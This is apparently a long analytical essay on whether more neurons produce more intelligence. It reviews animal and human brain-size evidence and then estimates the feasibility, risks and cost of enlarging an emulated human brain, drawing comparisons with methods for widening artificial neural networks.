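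Encephalization quotient (EQ) ranks humans highest but is a poor guide to cognitive ability in other species. Capuchin monkeys have higher EQs than gorillas but weaker cognitive abilities, which *A Comparative Perspective on the Cerebello-Cerebral System and Its Link to Cognition* cites as evidence against the measure. In 2007, Robert Deaner and colleagues compared several measures of brain size with the performance of non-human primates across many published experiments. Absolute brain size predicted performance best, and adjusting for body size made the prediction worse. According to *Socioecological complexity in primate groups and its cognitive correlates*, primate studies consistently favour either absolute brain size or the ratio of neocortex to the rest of the brain.

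Evan MacLean and colleagues (2014) extended the comparison to 567 animals from 36 species, using two tests that nearly any animal could attempt. In the first, an animal learned that food was always in the same place, then watched the experimenter move it. Searching in the old place counted as an error. In the second, the animal learned to get food from an opaque cylinder through its open end. The experimenter then switched to a transparent cylinder, and an animal that reached straight for the visible food bumped into the wall. Species with larger brains in absolute terms made fewer mistakes.

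Later work has narrowed this result considerably. *Self-control has a social role in primates, but not in other mammals or birds*, a 2025 reanalysis, points out that the correlation held among anthropoids, the group that includes monkeys and apes (p < 0.01), but not among other mammals (p = 0.71). Anthropoids were the only group that beat chance on the test with the moved food, although the data included just three species of bird. *The comparative science of "self-control"* praises the size of the project but doubts that it reveals how self-control evolved. Not reaching through a wall is much simpler than giving up a small reward now for a larger one later.

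Neuron number might predict intelligence better than brain size does, but the evidence is thin. Caspar and colleagues know of only one study, by Daniel Sol and colleagues, that used actual neuron counts and accounted for how closely the species are related. This matters because closely related species inherit both their brains and their habits from a common ancestor, so they are not independent evidence. Sol's group found that birds with more neurons, both in absolute terms and after adjusting for body size, more often invent new ways of feeding in the wild.

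Caspar and colleagues call neuron counts "noisy" predictors and find it implausible that adding unspecified forebrain neurons would by itself produce new abilities. They calculate that body mass accounts for around 90 percent of the variation in forebrain neuron counts among primates. Large primates also tend to live longer and mature more slowly, so it is hard to separate the benefit of more neurons from that of a longer childhood. Some of the extra neurons may serve the larger body. If so, an enlarged emulation with an ordinary human body could have an advantage over a large animal, because it could use all its extra neurons for other purposes.

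### Small brains that do well

Crows and parrots are a problem for any theory based on absolute brain size. *Ravens, New Caledonian crows and jackdaws parallel great apes in motor self-regulation* reports that these three members of the crow family did as well as great apes on tests of the self-restraint MacLean's group had measured. Crow and parrot brains weigh between 1 and 25 grams, while a chimpanzee's weighs about 400 grams, according to *Evolutionary Trajectories of Consciousness*.

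Much of the explanation is that birds' neurons are densely packed. Seweryn Olkowicz and colleagues counted about 1.2 billion neurons in a raven's pallium, the part of a bird's forebrain that corresponds to the cortex. That is more than a third of the number in a minke whale's cortex, in a brain nearly 200 times lighter. Birds are therefore evidence against brain size as an explanation of intelligence, but they partly support neuron number.

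But 1.2 billion neurons is only about a seventh of a gorilla's count. If ravens match apes, the arrangement of their neurons must make up much of the difference. Neurons in the pallium form dense clusters instead of the layers found in the mammalian cortex, although *NSF Workshop Report* notes that the pallium's sensory regions contain some layers and columns. *Evolutionary Trajectories of Consciousness* lists four features that complex cognition in birds may require. One is a large number of neurons that combine information from different sources. The other three concern organisation: a region resembling the prefrontal cortex, a dense supply of dopamine, and patterns of activity that sustain working memory.

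How closely ravens match apes depends on whether the cylinder test is a good one. Parrots are among the best animals at waiting for a larger reward, yet they have done poorly on the cylinder test. *Are parrots poor at motor self-regulation or is the cylinder task poor at measuring it?* questions the test for this reason. An animal's experience with transparent objects may affect its score as much as its brain does.

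Barton and Barrett (2025), in *Embodied cognitive evolution and the limits of convergence*, reject the idea that the cortex or pallium is a general-purpose computer whose capacity grows with its number of neurons. They argue that thinking evolved together with perception, movement and emotion. On their view, a species with a large cortex has extra neurons for its particular way of life, and there may be no general intelligence for added neurons to increase. That conclusion seems too strong for humans, whose scores on very different mental tests correlate. But their argument is a good reason to expect that extra neurons would help only with tasks whose circuits they joined.

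### Breeding fish for larger brains

Experiments that enlarge the brains of some animals and compare them with others of the same species avoid most of these difficulties. Kotrschal, Rogell and colleagues (2013), in *Artificial Selection on Relative Brain Size in the Guppy*, did this by selective breeding. They set up three separate populations of guppies, with 75 breeding pairs in each. From each population they bred one line from parents with large brains for their body length and another from parents with small ones. Repeating the experiment in three populations made it less likely that a chance genetic difference between two lines would be mistaken for an effect of brain size.

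The large-brained and small-brained guppy lines differed by about 9 percent in relative brain size after two generations and by 15.4 percent after five, with an 11.9 percent difference in the number of neurons. The difference in brain size between the large-brained lines and ordinary guppies was smaller.

Large-brained female guppies did better than small-brained ones at learning to use the number of symbols on a card to find food. Males showed no such benefit in that task, but large-brained males learned a maze faster when there was a female at the end (Kotrschal, Corral-Lopez and colleagues 2014, *A larger brain confers a benefit*). In a third experiment, 96 females from the seventh generation had to keep relearning which of two choices led to food, and brain size did not predict their learning strategies (*Brain size does not predict learning strategies in a serial reversal learning test*).

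The larger-brained fish had smaller guts and about a fifth fewer offspring. These drawbacks would not apply to an emulation, which has no gut and needs only more hardware. The anthropologist Leslie Aiello, who helped develop the idea that brains and guts compete for energy, warned in National Geographic's *Scientists breed smarter fish but reveal the costs of big brains* against extending the conclusion beyond guppies until someone had repeated the work in mammals.

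The biologists Susan Healy and Candy Rowe doubted that the first experiment had shown better learning. Kotrschal, Rogell and colleagues (2013) replied in *The benefit of evolving a larger brain* that large-brained females had outperformed the others in a learning task, and the later maze result supports them. But breeding for brain size also changed the guppies' temperament, and Kotrschal, Lievens and colleagues (2014) found a genetic link between brain size and personality in *Artificial selection on relative brain size reveals a positive genetic correlation*. A fish that explores more readily may find food or a mate sooner without learning any better. The guppies are still the best evidence that enlarging a brain can improve some kinds of learning, although the improvement is uneven and might come partly from temperament.

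Ordinary laboratory mice have not shown a similar pattern. Caspar and colleagues cite work by Kleber Neves and others that found no link between a mouse's number of neurons and its performance.

### Giving mice a human gene

Wieland Huttner's group at the Max Planck Institute of Molecular Cell Biology and Genetics in Dresden has enlarged the mammalian cortex more directly, using ARHGAP11B, a gene found only in humans. During development, progenitor cells divide to produce the neurons of the cortex. ARHGAP11B makes some of these progenitors multiply for longer before turning into neurons, so the cortex has more neurons.

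In 2021 Lei Xing and colleagues in this group bred mice that carried the gene. Mouse Genome Informatics, a database of mouse genetics, lists about 50 percent more dividing cells among the affected progenitors before birth. The adult mice had a wider and thicker neocortex with more neurons in its upper layers, which connect different parts of the cortex. The deep layers did not gain neurons. The neurons' dendrites had normal length and branching, so the change was close to enlarging an emulation by adding neurons of a standard kind.

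The researchers gave the mice four tests of learning and memory. In one, the cage had water bottles in its corners, but the mice could drink in only one corner, and the correct corner kept changing. Mice with the human gene made fewer mistakes than ordinary mice. They did no better at learning the location of an escape hole in a maze or at remembering a place where they had received a shock. They were also less anxious, and spent longer in the brightly lit middle of an open arena.

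The evidence is weaker than Huttner suggests in MPI-CBG's announcement, *Human-specific gene makes mice smarter*, where he concludes that the larger neocortex improves cognitive performance. If the gene had no effect on learning and each of four independent tests had a 5 percent chance of a false positive, the chance of at least one false positive would be 19 percent. Calmer mice might also make fewer errors because they are less stressed when the rule changes. Mice with a damaged version of Aspm, a gene whose loss makes human brains abnormally small, also learn places unusually well in the same type of cage but have poor memory for objects, so a good score there does not establish that a mouse has become more intelligent in general.

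The gene has larger effects on the anatomy of other animals. Kalebic, Gilardi and colleagues (2018) found in *Human-specific ARHGAP11B induces hallmarks of neocortical expansion in developing ferret neocortex* that it lengthened the period in which ferrets produce neurons and increased the number of neurons in the upper layers of the neocortex. Michael Heide and colleagues then produced fetuses of marmosets, small monkeys whose cortex is nearly smooth, that carried the gene along with the human DNA that normally controls it. *Human-Specific Genes, Cortical Progenitor Cells, and Microcephaly* reports that the fetuses had a larger neocortex that had begun to fold. The researchers ended the pregnancies before birth because they could not foresee how the gene would affect the monkeys' minds, so the experiment provides no evidence about intelligence.

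In 2025, Debra Silver's group at Duke University gave mice the human version of HARE5, a stretch of DNA that controls how active a nearby gene is. The mice's brains grew about 6.5 percent larger, but the main results concerned the development and activity of the cortex, not intelligence. *A humanized NOVA1 splicing factor alters mouse vocal communications*, from the same year, reports that changing a single building block of the protein NOVA1 to its human form altered the calls that mice make without changing their brain size relative to their bodies. Some of what distinguishes human brains may therefore be unrelated to size, and enlarging an emulation would add nothing new of that sort.

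### Extra neurons that do harm

A developing brain normally produces surplus neurons, many of which die. Researchers can block this process, which leaves the animal with extra neurons. *Transgenic mice with neuronal overexpression of bcl-2 gene* (Rondi-Reig, Lemaigre-Dubreuil and colleagues, 2001) reports that mice with a human gene that protects neurons from dying were slower than normal mice to learn where a platform lay hidden under water. *Enhanced Purkinje cell survival but compromised cerebellar function* (Goswami, Martin and colleagues, 2005) reports that when only the Purkinje cells, the large neurons that carry the output of the cerebellar cortex, were protected, more of them survived but the cerebellum worked worse.

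Cajal–Retzius cells help organise the brain before birth, and most die afterwards. *Aberrant survival of hippocampal Cajal-Retzius cells leads to memory deficits* (2023) describes mice in which these cells survived in the hippocampus. The mice had poorer memory and abnormal brain rhythms, and were more prone to seizures. The surviving cells were healthy but stayed active in circuits that normally mature without them.

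These experiments suggest that enlarging an emulation's brain could fail even if every added neuron works perfectly. The new neurons could upset the existing balance between cells that excite and cells that inhibit one another, and the first sign might be seizures.

### When human brains grow too large

Some autistic children have unusually large brains. In 2011, Eric Courchesne and colleagues examined the brains of seven autistic boys and six other boys who had died between the ages of 2 and 16. The autistic boys' brains weighed about 18 percent more than normal for their age. They also had 67 percent more neurons in the prefrontal cortex, the region most often linked to reasoning, with an average of 1.94 billion compared with 1.16 billion in the other boys. The sample was very small, but the autistic boys did not have the exceptional intelligence that a simple theory of neuron number would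 predict.

Many autistic people are highly intelligent, but a large brain does not seem to be the reason. David Amaral and colleagues at the University of California, Davis, found that about 15 percent of autistic boys have brains that are abnormally large for their height, and that these boys tend to have lower IQs than other autistic boys.

Duplications of 1q21.1, a region of chromosome 1, provide another test of whether larger brains work better. People with an extra copy of this region tend to have large heads, and people missing one of the usual two copies tend to have small heads. Both groups have higher rates of developmental delay and intellectual disability, although many carriers have few or no symptoms.

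The region contains genes that may have helped to enlarge the human brain during evolution. *The case for DUF1220 domain dosage as a primary contributor to anthropoid brain expansion* argues that one repeated DNA sequence concentrated there increased neuron number, brain size and cognitive ability as it multiplied in monkeys, apes and humans. The duplication disorder does not refute this hypothesis about evolution. Extra copies of the sequence alone should make people more intelligent as well as larger-headed, but the duplication also copies many unrelated genes, any of which could do harm.

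In all these conditions, it is hard to tell whether the harm comes from the brain's size or from whatever enlarged it. For example, mutations that disable PTEN, a gene that limits cell growth, can cause both a very large head and autism or intellectual disability. Mice that lack the gene in some of their neurons develop oversized cells with too many branches and connections, and they have seizures and behave abnormally towards other mice. The drug rapamycin reduces both the overgrowth and the abnormal behaviour, but it acts on the growth pathway that could be responsible for both, so this result does not show that the overgrowth causes the behaviour.

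The best evidence that a large brain is harmless in itself comes from benign familial macrocephaly, in which large heads are common in a family and development is normal. In disorders that involve an enlarged brain, most of the harm therefore probably comes from the cause of the growth rather than the size, at least when the enlargement is moderate.

An engineer enlarging an emulation could avoid one kind of harm by adding ordinary neurons without introducing a mutation that disrupts every cell. But in some disorders the mutation may cause harm by producing too many neurons or connections at the wrong time, and an engineer could easily do the same.

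### Allowing intelligence and producing it

More neurons probably allow more intelligence. Primates with more neurons generally perform better, guppies bred for larger brains learn some things faster, and among human siblings, the one with the larger brain tends to score slightly higher on cognitive tests. None of this evidence is decisive, but a brain with a tenth as many cortical neurons as a human brain probably could not do everything a human brain does.

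More neurons do not necessarily produce more intelligence. An elephant has 171 billion more neurons than a human, but about 10 billion fewer in its cortex. The mice with extra Purkinje cells had neurons of the right type in the right region, but their cerebellum still worked less well. Whether extra neurons help can depend on what they connect to and when they join the circuit.

The experiments with guppies and ARHGAP11B don't show whether adding neurons to a fully developed brain would make it more intelligent, because those animals, like people with large brains, had their extra neurons from early in life. The closest evidence comes from the hippocampus of adult mice, one of the few places in a mammal's brain where new neurons form throughout life. Amar Sahay and colleagues (2011) stopped many of these newborn cells from dying. The mice became better at distinguishing two similar chambers,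 only one of which was dangerous, but did not improve on standard tests of spatial learning or object memory.

Sahay's group prevented the cells from dying by removing Bax, a gene involved in cell death. Mice whose Cajal–Retzius cells were kept alive by blocking the same mechanism had worse memories. The results may differ because the adult hippocampus normally connects newborn neurons to its circuits, whereas leftover Cajal–Retzius cells have no useful function there. The adult human cortex receives few new neurons, if any, so it probably has no process for connecting them, and neither would an emulation of it.

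## How an emulated brain could be enlarged

Anyone enlarging an emulation would have to supply the process for connecting new neurons that the adult cortex seems to lack. *Biological superintelligence*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives a larger number of neurons as its example of how people might enhance an emulation. The argument that this would work has four premises:

1. Having more neurons helps to cause higher intelligence.
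2. Human brains stopped growing for biological reasons that do not apply to software.
3. Engineers can wire new tissue by following statistical rules measured in real brains.
4. The emulation's own learning will put the new tissue to use.

The number of neurons probably contributes to intelligence, although its effect among humans looks small. AI Impacts' *Sources of advantage for digital agents over biological agents* quotes Bostrom's bolder claim that minor changes in brain volume and wiring can have major consequences, as the difference between humans and other apes shows. But evolution changed both together, and an engineer would not know which wiring changes mattered.

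Sotala (2012), in *Advantages of Artificial Intelligences, Uploads, and Digital Minds*, explains more carefully what extra hardware might do and lists several advantages a software mind could have over a biological one. It could run faster, and even a 10 percent speedup would give it more than an extra month each year. It could improve its own algorithms, edit its motivation or design new mental modules, such as a "codic cortex" that perceives computer code as directly as the visual cortex perceives objects. It could also copy itself, cooperate closely with its copies and avoid some human biases. Sotala expects emulations to find self-modification harder than purpose-built artificial minds would.

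Enlarging an emulated brain would use what Sotala calls parallel power, the ability to do more things at once. Amdahl's law gives the speed-up from using n processors instead of one as 1/((1 − f) + f/n), where f is the share of the work that can run in parallel. If f is 0.9, a second processor makes the program 1.8 times faster, and no number of processors can make it more than ten times faster. Parallel hardware can still handle a larger problem in the same time. Sotala suggests that a mind with more parallel hardware might have something like a larger working memory, and so could pursue more trains of thought and weigh more considerations at once. He supports this with correlations between brain size and intelligence in rats, in humans and across species.

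However, working memory may not depend on the number of neurons. People have 16 billion cortical neurons but can hold only about four items in mind at once. *Coalescing Minds* (Sotala and Valpola, 2012) describes attention as a competition in which cortical areas support one another's interpretations until most of them represent the same thing. If that is right, extra neurons might represent the winning thought in more detail without making room for a second one.

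### Which biological limits disappear

Natural selection stops enlarging a brain when the benefit of a little more tissue no longer outweighs the drawbacks. If the drawbacks were large, the benefit of more tissue was still considerable when growth stopped, and an emulation without those drawbacks could gain it. This is a good reason to expect some benefit from enlargement, but we can't infer from it how quickly the benefit shrinks as the brain grows. The benefit here is also the number of surviving children, which is different from the ability to produce proofs or inventions.

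Larger brains certainly needed a lot of energy. Scientific American's *The Physical Limits to Genius* reports that the brain makes up 2 percent of an adult's weight but uses 20 percent of the body's energy at rest, and 65 percent in a newborn. Other great apes have to forage for up to eight hours a day to feed smaller brains, and Herculano-Houzel thinks our ancestors could feed larger ones only because they learned to cook. The table compares these and other limits in a living brain and in an emulation.

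| Limit | In a living brain | In an emulation |
|---|---|---|
| Birth and skull | The head must fit through the mother's pelvis | Disappears |
| Energy and heat | The brain runs on about 20 watts | Becomes an electricity bill |
| Signal delay | Doubling an axon's width doubles its energy use but speeds signals by only about 40 percent | The operator can set any delay, but short ones slow the program |
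| Wiring volume | White matter grows faster than grey matter | Becomes memory and network traffic |
| Unreliable ion channels | Axons thinner than 150 to 200 nanometres fire at random | The operator can reduce the noise |
| Sparse connections | Each neuron reaches a smaller share of the others | Remains |
| Time to learn | Two decades of development | Remains, though the emulation may run faster |

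Energy would be expensive but would not limit the size of an emulation. An H100 can draw 700 watts, so the 20,000 chips in the informal estimate would use 14 megawatts, about 700,000 times as much as a brain uses. An emulation twice as large would need 28 megawatts, which a modern data centre could easily supply.

Programs like the one on LineShine use the brain's natural signal delays to do other work while messages travel. Shortening the delays to help distant regions work together would leave less time for that work. Removing them would force the program to wait for every message, so the emulation would run more slowly. Circuits that had adapted to signals arriving at particular times might also stop working properly.

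Sparse connectivity is a property of the network itself, so running a brain in software does not remove it. If the number of neurons doubles and each keeps the same number of synapses, the chance that any two neurons connect directly falls by half. Restoring that chance would take four times the original number of synapses. Brains compensate by dividing into specialised areas with few direct links between them. The theoretical neurobiologist Mark Changizi told Scientific American that these divisions are "backbends" that a large brain has to do to stay connected, not evidence that it is smarter.

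Enlargement would affect indirect connections much less. In a randomly wired network of N neurons with k connections each, a signal needs roughly ln N / ln k steps to get from one neuron to any other. With 16 billion neurons and 10,000 connections each, that is 2.55 steps, and doubling the number of neurons raises it to 2.63. Real cortical wiring is mostly local, so its paths are longer, but a moderate enlargement probably wouldn't leave neurons isolated.

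Enlarging an emulated brain may bring some diminishing returns even without the biological constraints. Vijay Balasubramanian, a physicist who studies how neurons encode information, considers it "very likely" that adding brain cells brings smaller and smaller gains in intelligence. Part of his reasoning concerns energy, which matters less for an emulation. But even with cheap electricity, new neurons may duplicate what existing ones do.

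### Adding the neurons

The operator first has to decide which regions to enlarge. Reasoning depends heavily on the frontal and parietal lobes, but nobody knows which region limits a particular person's performance. Enlarging the wrong one might slightly sharpen the emulation's eyesight without improving its mathematical ability. Enlarging the whole cortex by 10 percent, together with the thalamus that relays its signals, would avoid having to guess, but would add 1.6 billion cortical neurons, many in areas for vision or movement.

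The new neurons must also be of the right types. The cortex has roughly four excitatory neurons for every inhibitory one, and each group includes many varieties with different shapes and ion channels. One participant in *Does davidad's uploading moonshot work?*, a dialogue about building human emulations before 2040, expects at least dozens of membrane proteins to affect signals in very different ways. The participant puts the chance that these proteins hold up the project at about 70 percent. An operator with a working emulation would already have solved this problem and could copy its cell models, but would then have to reset the copies' synapses, which store some of what the original cells had learned.

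The next step is to connect the neurons. From maps of small pieces of cortex, researchers can measure how often one type of cell connects to another at a given distance. If two types connect 10 percent of the time at some distance, the program joins one in ten such pairs at random. Connections between regions are harder to reproduce, because there are few of them and no complete human map. Burke Rosen and Eric Halgren estimated from scans and fibre counts that only about 6,200 axons link the median pair of cortical areas in the same hemisphere. Mistakes in these links could impair the emulation, since in a study of 29 people, those with the most direct and fastest communication between regions had the best working memory.

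Statistics may be enough for untrained tissue, which has no memories to get wrong. But the new neurons must also connect to old ones, each of which already has about 10,000 inputs. If every old neuron gains 2,000 inputs and loses none, its total rises by 20 percent. If the total has to stay the same, the neuron must lose 2,000 existing synapses, some of which may hold memories, and the emulation might forget a language or how to read music.

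New connections could also destabilise the activity of the whole brain. If each spike triggers an average of R further spikes, and R is below 1, a steady input of I spikes per second produces a total of I/(1 − R) spikes per second. Jens Wilting and Viola Priesemann estimated in 2018 that R is about 0.98 in the cortex of living animals, which makes total activity 50 times the input. If the new synapses raised R to 0.99, activity would double. If they raised R to 1 or above, activity would grow until something stopped it, as in a seizure. Inhibitory neurons normally prevent this, but only if they connect to the right cells in the right numbers. Too much inhibition would leave parts of the brain almost silent.

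Real neurons help keep activity stable by strengthening or weakening all their synapses together when they fire too little or too much. This takes hours to days, so the operator would have to start with weak connections and strengthen them gradually. If a seizure began, the operator could restore a saved state. A subtler danger, raised by one participant in the dialogue about davidad's plan, is that researchers will keep adjusting parameters until a bad model fits the data very well. He also points out that nearly any network with feedback produces rhythms, so normal-looking brain waves would be weak evidence that the new circuits work.

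The emulation can then begin to learn. The operator could make synapses change quickly in the new tissue, as in a child, and more slowly in the old tissue to protect existing skills. Adding neurons a few percent at a time might help too. Sotala and Valpola cite a French civil servant as evidence that adult brains adapt to slow change. Over many years, fluid had compressed his brain into a thin layer. He held a job and had a family, but his IQ was 75, so his brain had not adapted completely.

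To test the result, the operator would compare the enlarged emulation with a copy that had spent the same subjective time studying without new neurons, so as not to mistake the benefit of practice for a benefit of size. The operator could also temporarily silence the new neurons. If performance does not change, the emulation is not using them. If it does worse than before the enlargement, the old circuits have come to depend on the new ones, without the emulation necessarily having gained anything. Going by the human correlations, a 10 percent enlargement might add only about three IQ points, so the operator would have to test many copies on many problems to detect the gain.

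### Whether new neurons join old circuits

Living brains provide some evidence that learning can put new neurons to use. In the hippocampus of adult mice, newborn neurons take about a month to start working in the circuit, and many die first. When Ayumu Tashiro and colleagues (2006) removed a learning-related receptor from some of these cells, those cells died more often than their neighbours. New neurons therefore seem to compete to survive, and their inputs affect which ones do. An operator could imitate this by adding more neurons than the emulation needs and deleting those that stay idle.

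Transplants show that the adult cortex can sometimes accept new neurons too. Susanne Falkner and colleagues (2016) killed certain neurons in the visual cortex of adult mice and replaced them with neurons from mouse embryos. Over the following weeks, the transplanted cells received connections from the appropriate regions and began to respond to particular visual patterns, much as the lost cells had.

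In that experiment the new neurons filled a gap, whereas enlargement adds neurons to a brain that is missing none. Sofia Grade and colleagues (2022) compared transplants into injured and intact cortex. The transplanted neurons received inputs from the correct regions in both cases, but too few in intact cortex and too many after an injury. This is probably the closest experiment to enlarging an adult brain, and it suggests that new neurons remain mostly unconnected in healthy circuits. An engineer could avoid the shortage by specifying the connections directly, but would still depend on learning to make them useful.

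Transplants can also make old tissue easier to change. When Melissa Davis and colleagues (2015) placed immature inhibitory neurons in the visual cortex of adult mice, the cortex became plastic again, as it is in young animals, and the mice recovered vision they had lost through deprivation early in life. A similar change in an emulation might help old circuits adapt to new neurons, but it would also put existing skills at greater risk.

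Human neurons can even work in the brain of another species. Omer Revah and colleagues (2022) transplanted organoids, small clumps of human brain tissue grown from stem cells, into the cortex of newborn rats. The tissue grew to fill about a third of one hemisphere, and its neurons responded when the researchers moved the rats' whiskers. The researchers also taught the rats to lick a spout for water when light activated the human neurons. The rats had no obvious memory problems or seizures, but the researchers did not report that these rats learned better than others. Dennis Jgamadze and colleagues (2023) put organoids into the injured visual cortex of adult rats, where some of the neurons responded to what the rats saw.

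Foreign neurons can therefore receive signals and influence behaviour, at least in young or damaged brains. None of these experiments made a healthy adult animal more intelligent. Most were attempts to repair damage, so they give little idea of what an intact brain would gain.

### How engineers widen artificial networks

Researchers can already enlarge trained artificial neural networks without changing what they do. The technique became widely known through Net2Net, which Tianqi Chen, Ian Goodfellow and Jonathon Shlens published in 2015. Suppose a unit produces an output h, which the next layer multiplies by a weight v. The engineer duplicates the unit, so both copies receive the same inputs and produce h, and halves the outgoing weights. The next layer receives

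(v/2) × h + (v/2) × h = v × h,

exactly as before. Further training can then make the two copies different and put the extra capacity to use. *When is Warmstarting Effective for Scaling Language Models?* (2026) still uses Net2Net as its main baseline for widening networks.

Another method connects new units but gives them no influence at first. *Successive Capacity Growth* (2026) uses it to enlarge a network that processes images. Each new attention head, a group of units that selects relevant information, starts with a copy of an existing head's input weights and output weights of zero. It therefore responds to images from the start but doesn't affect the rest of the network until training changes its output weights.

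The same methods could work on an emulation built from integrate-and-fire neurons. If an operator duplicated a neuron with all its inputs and halved the strength of both copies' outgoing synapses, the copies would fire together and their targets would receive the same current as before. In a more realistic model, the copies would soon fire at different times because synapses release their chemicals partly at random. Inputs to a dendrite also do not simply add up, so two half-strength synapses may not have the same effect as one at full strength.

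New neurons with silent outputs would be safer, and biology offers a possible model. Dimitra Vardalaki, Kwanghun Chung and Mark Harnett found in 2022 that about 30 percent of the synapses on certain neurons in the visual cortex of adult mice were silent but could become active. An emulated neuron whose output synapses were all silent would not disturb the old circuits at first.

Neither method guarantees what happens once learning starts. Someone who trains an artificial network can calculate how changing each weight would affect its errors, and can stop training at any time to check the result. A brain's synapses instead follow local rules, often strengthening when the cells on either side are active together, so a new neuron might learn to duplicate what the old circuit already does. An emulation would also have to keep learning as it worked, so its operator could not limit changes to a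 separate training period without preventing it from forming new memories the rest of the time.

Even in artificial networks, preserving the output does not ensure that the larger network will learn well. In *Preservation Is Not Enough for Width Growth*, Unlu (2026) doubled the width of a language model with 8.5 million parameters in several ways, then trained the enlarged networks further. Exact duplication worked best in every run of 16 training steps. In three runs of 128 steps with a fixed order of examples, a version whose added units started out inactive did better. When the order varied and some units were switched off at random during training, duplication again did better. The experiment was small, but all the enlarged networks came from the same trained model, so the differences must have arisen from how the new capacity was set up. Unlu also cites Chatzis and others, who warn that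 added neurons can remain effectively unused.

Where the new units go may matter too. *Beyond Sunk Costs* found that widening a language model usually reduced its accuracy less than adding layers did, even when neither method preserved the output exactly. By analogy, adding neurons to an existing region may be safer than inserting a new region between two that already communicate.

A more discouraging result for anyone who wants to enlarge an adult brain comes from Liew and Kato (2025), in *Reusing Overtrained Language Models Saturates Scaling*. In more than 450 training runs, they measured how the length of a model's original training affected what it gained from later training, including after they had enlarged it. They found that the error L fitted

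L = A × D₁^(−α₁) × D₂^(−α₂ + α₃ log D₁) + E,

where D₁ is the amount of text in the original training, D₂ is the amount used afterwards, and the other terms are positive constants. A model with more original training starts the second stage with a lower error. But the exponent of D₂ moves closer to zero as D₁ grows, so further training helps less. For example, if the exponent were −0.10, ten times as much further training would remove 21 percent of the avoidable error. If it were −0.05, the same training would remove only 11 percent.

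An adult brain has had decades of training, so enlarging it could bring disappointing returns for the same reason. The comparison is loose, because brains and language models learn by different rules, and enlarging a brain would also have to preserve the person's memories. Liew and Kato also used their formula to calculate when training a larger model from scratch would be better than enlarging an old one. For an emulation, the equivalent of training from scratch would be to start with an infant.

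### Growing up large, adding an exocortex or joining two brains

Enlarging an emulated infant brain would give it extra neurons while its circuits were still forming, as happens in large-brained guppies and people. The builders would need a model of how a brain develops from infancy to adulthood, including the years when it forms surplus synapses and then removes many of them. They would also need to scan the brain of an infant who had died, or assemble a generic infant brain from many people's data.

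The result would be a new person, without any scanned adult's knowledge or memories, and nobody would know whether the enlargement had worked until the child grew up. Running the child faster would shorten the wait, but the carers would have to be emulations running at the same speed, because ordinary people would talk too slowly for the child. A mistake in the design could leave the child with a lifelong disability that nobody noticed for years.

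Adding an exocortex would leave the existing cortex mostly unchanged. Sotala and Valpola use the term for an artificial extension that works with the brain as closely as the brain's own parts work with one another. They originally had in mind a device attached to a living brain, which might gradually take over the brain's functions as the brain aged. In an emulation, the exocortex would be another program and would not need to consist of emulated neurons. A more efficient artificial network might do the same work with far less hardware, if the cortex could learn to communicate with it.

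Sotala and Valpola think an emulated brain could be enlarged, because most cortical areas seem able to process any kind of information. When surgeons redirected signals from young animals' eyes to the part of the cortex that normally handles sound, that part developed visual representations. Adults can learn to use images delivered as patterns of stimulation on the tongue as a kind of sight. Rats with electrodes in two parts of their cortex have also learned to control signals from one using feedback delivered to the other. These results suggest that a brain can learn to interpret a new input, but interpreting a camera image is easier than sharing the work of abstract thought. Sotala and Valpola also assumed that researchers already understood fairly well how the cortex processes information, which still looks optimistic today.

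Even if they are connected properly, the brain and the exocortex must learn what each other's signals mean. Sotala and Valpola expect this to take "at least days but more likely months or even years", as learning a skill or recovering from a brain injury does. They suggest keeping part of the exocortex plastic or regularly adding fresh areas, which would let an adult go on learning like a child. An operator could disconnect an exocortex that did not work, at least before the brain came to rely on it.

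Joining two emulated brains would double the number of neurons without adding any untrained tissue. The two halves of a human brain communicate mainly through the corpus callosum, a bundle of 200 to 250 million axons. Sotala and Valpola estimate that joining two minds would take connections on a similar scale, probably millions at least. In software, connecting neurons in different brains might be no harder than connecting neurons in the same brain. The links would also need little extra computing power. Even if 250 million new axons made 10,000 synapses each, they would add 2.5 trillion synapses, less than 1 percent of the number already in the two brains.

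When surgeons cut the corpus callosum, each hemisphere can behave in some ways like a separate mind. Sotala and Valpola expect joining brains to reverse this and produce one mind with access to both sets of knowledge. An economist joined to a physicist might notice a connection between their fields that neither would have known to ask about. But they expect such a mind to have only one focus of attention, so it would not pursue twice as many thoughts. They also acknowledge that nobody knows what kind of merger would produce a sane mind.

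One partial precedent for connecting brains is the case of Krista and Tatiana Hogan, Canadian twins born in 2006 who are joined at the head and have a bridge of tissue between their thalami. Their family and doctors report that each can sense some of what the other sees and feels, although they have separate personalities. The case suggests that two brains can share signals, but it is weaker evidence that two adults could learn to do so, because the twins' brains have been connected since before birth. No one has reported that the connection makes them unusually intelligent.

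Joining two copies of the same emulation would be easier than joining emulations of different people. Every neuron in one copy has an exact counterpart in the other, so engineers would know at once which cells should communicate. But the copies would begin with the same knowledge and blind spots, so they might have little to tell each other. Joining different people would offer more new knowledge, but would require much more learning and risk a conflict between their values.

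### The cost of a larger brain

If the number of neurons doubles and each keeps the same number of synapses, memory and computation also double. If each neuron also has 20 percent more synapses, the total number of synapses rises by a factor of 2 × 1.2 = 2.4. Since synapses account for nearly all the memory, the hardware needed rises by about as much. If an emulation of ordinary size needs 20,000 H100-equivalents and costs $40,000 per hour, as the informal estimate has it, an enlarged one would need 40,000 to 48,000 H100-equivalents and cost $80,000 to $96,000 per hour.

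Enlarging only the cortex would take almost as much computing power as enlarging the whole brain. The cortex has less than a fifth of the brain's neurons (16 billion), but the neocortex has 164 trillion of the 170 trillion synapses in the estimate. Doubling it would therefore increase the total number of synapses by a factor of 1.96. Enlarging a few selected regions would take much less computing power, but the operator would have to know which ones to choose.

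The learning period would be the larger expense. No experiment shows how long an adult brain would need to make full use of twice as many neurons, so any figure is a guess. Two subjective years might be enough if the process is like learning a difficult profession or recovering from a serious brain injury. Fifteen would be more realistic if the new tissue has to develop much as a brain does from early childhood to adulthood. The table gives the clock time and total cost for one enlarged emulation. The low end of each cost range assumes twice the hardware, and the high end assumes 2.4 times as much.

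| Subjective learning time | At real time | At five times real time |
|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 2 years, $1.4–1.7 billion | 5 months, $280–340 million |
| 5 years | 5 years, $3.5–4.2 billion | 1 year, $700–840 million |
| 15 years | 15 years, $10.5–12.6 billion | 3 years, $2.1–2.5 billion |

Each chip would hold no more neurons than before, so enlarging the brain would not necessarily slow the neuron updates. But a speed of five times real time was already optimistic for an ordinary emulation. At twice real time, five subjective years would take two and a half years and cost $1.8 billion to $2.1 billion.

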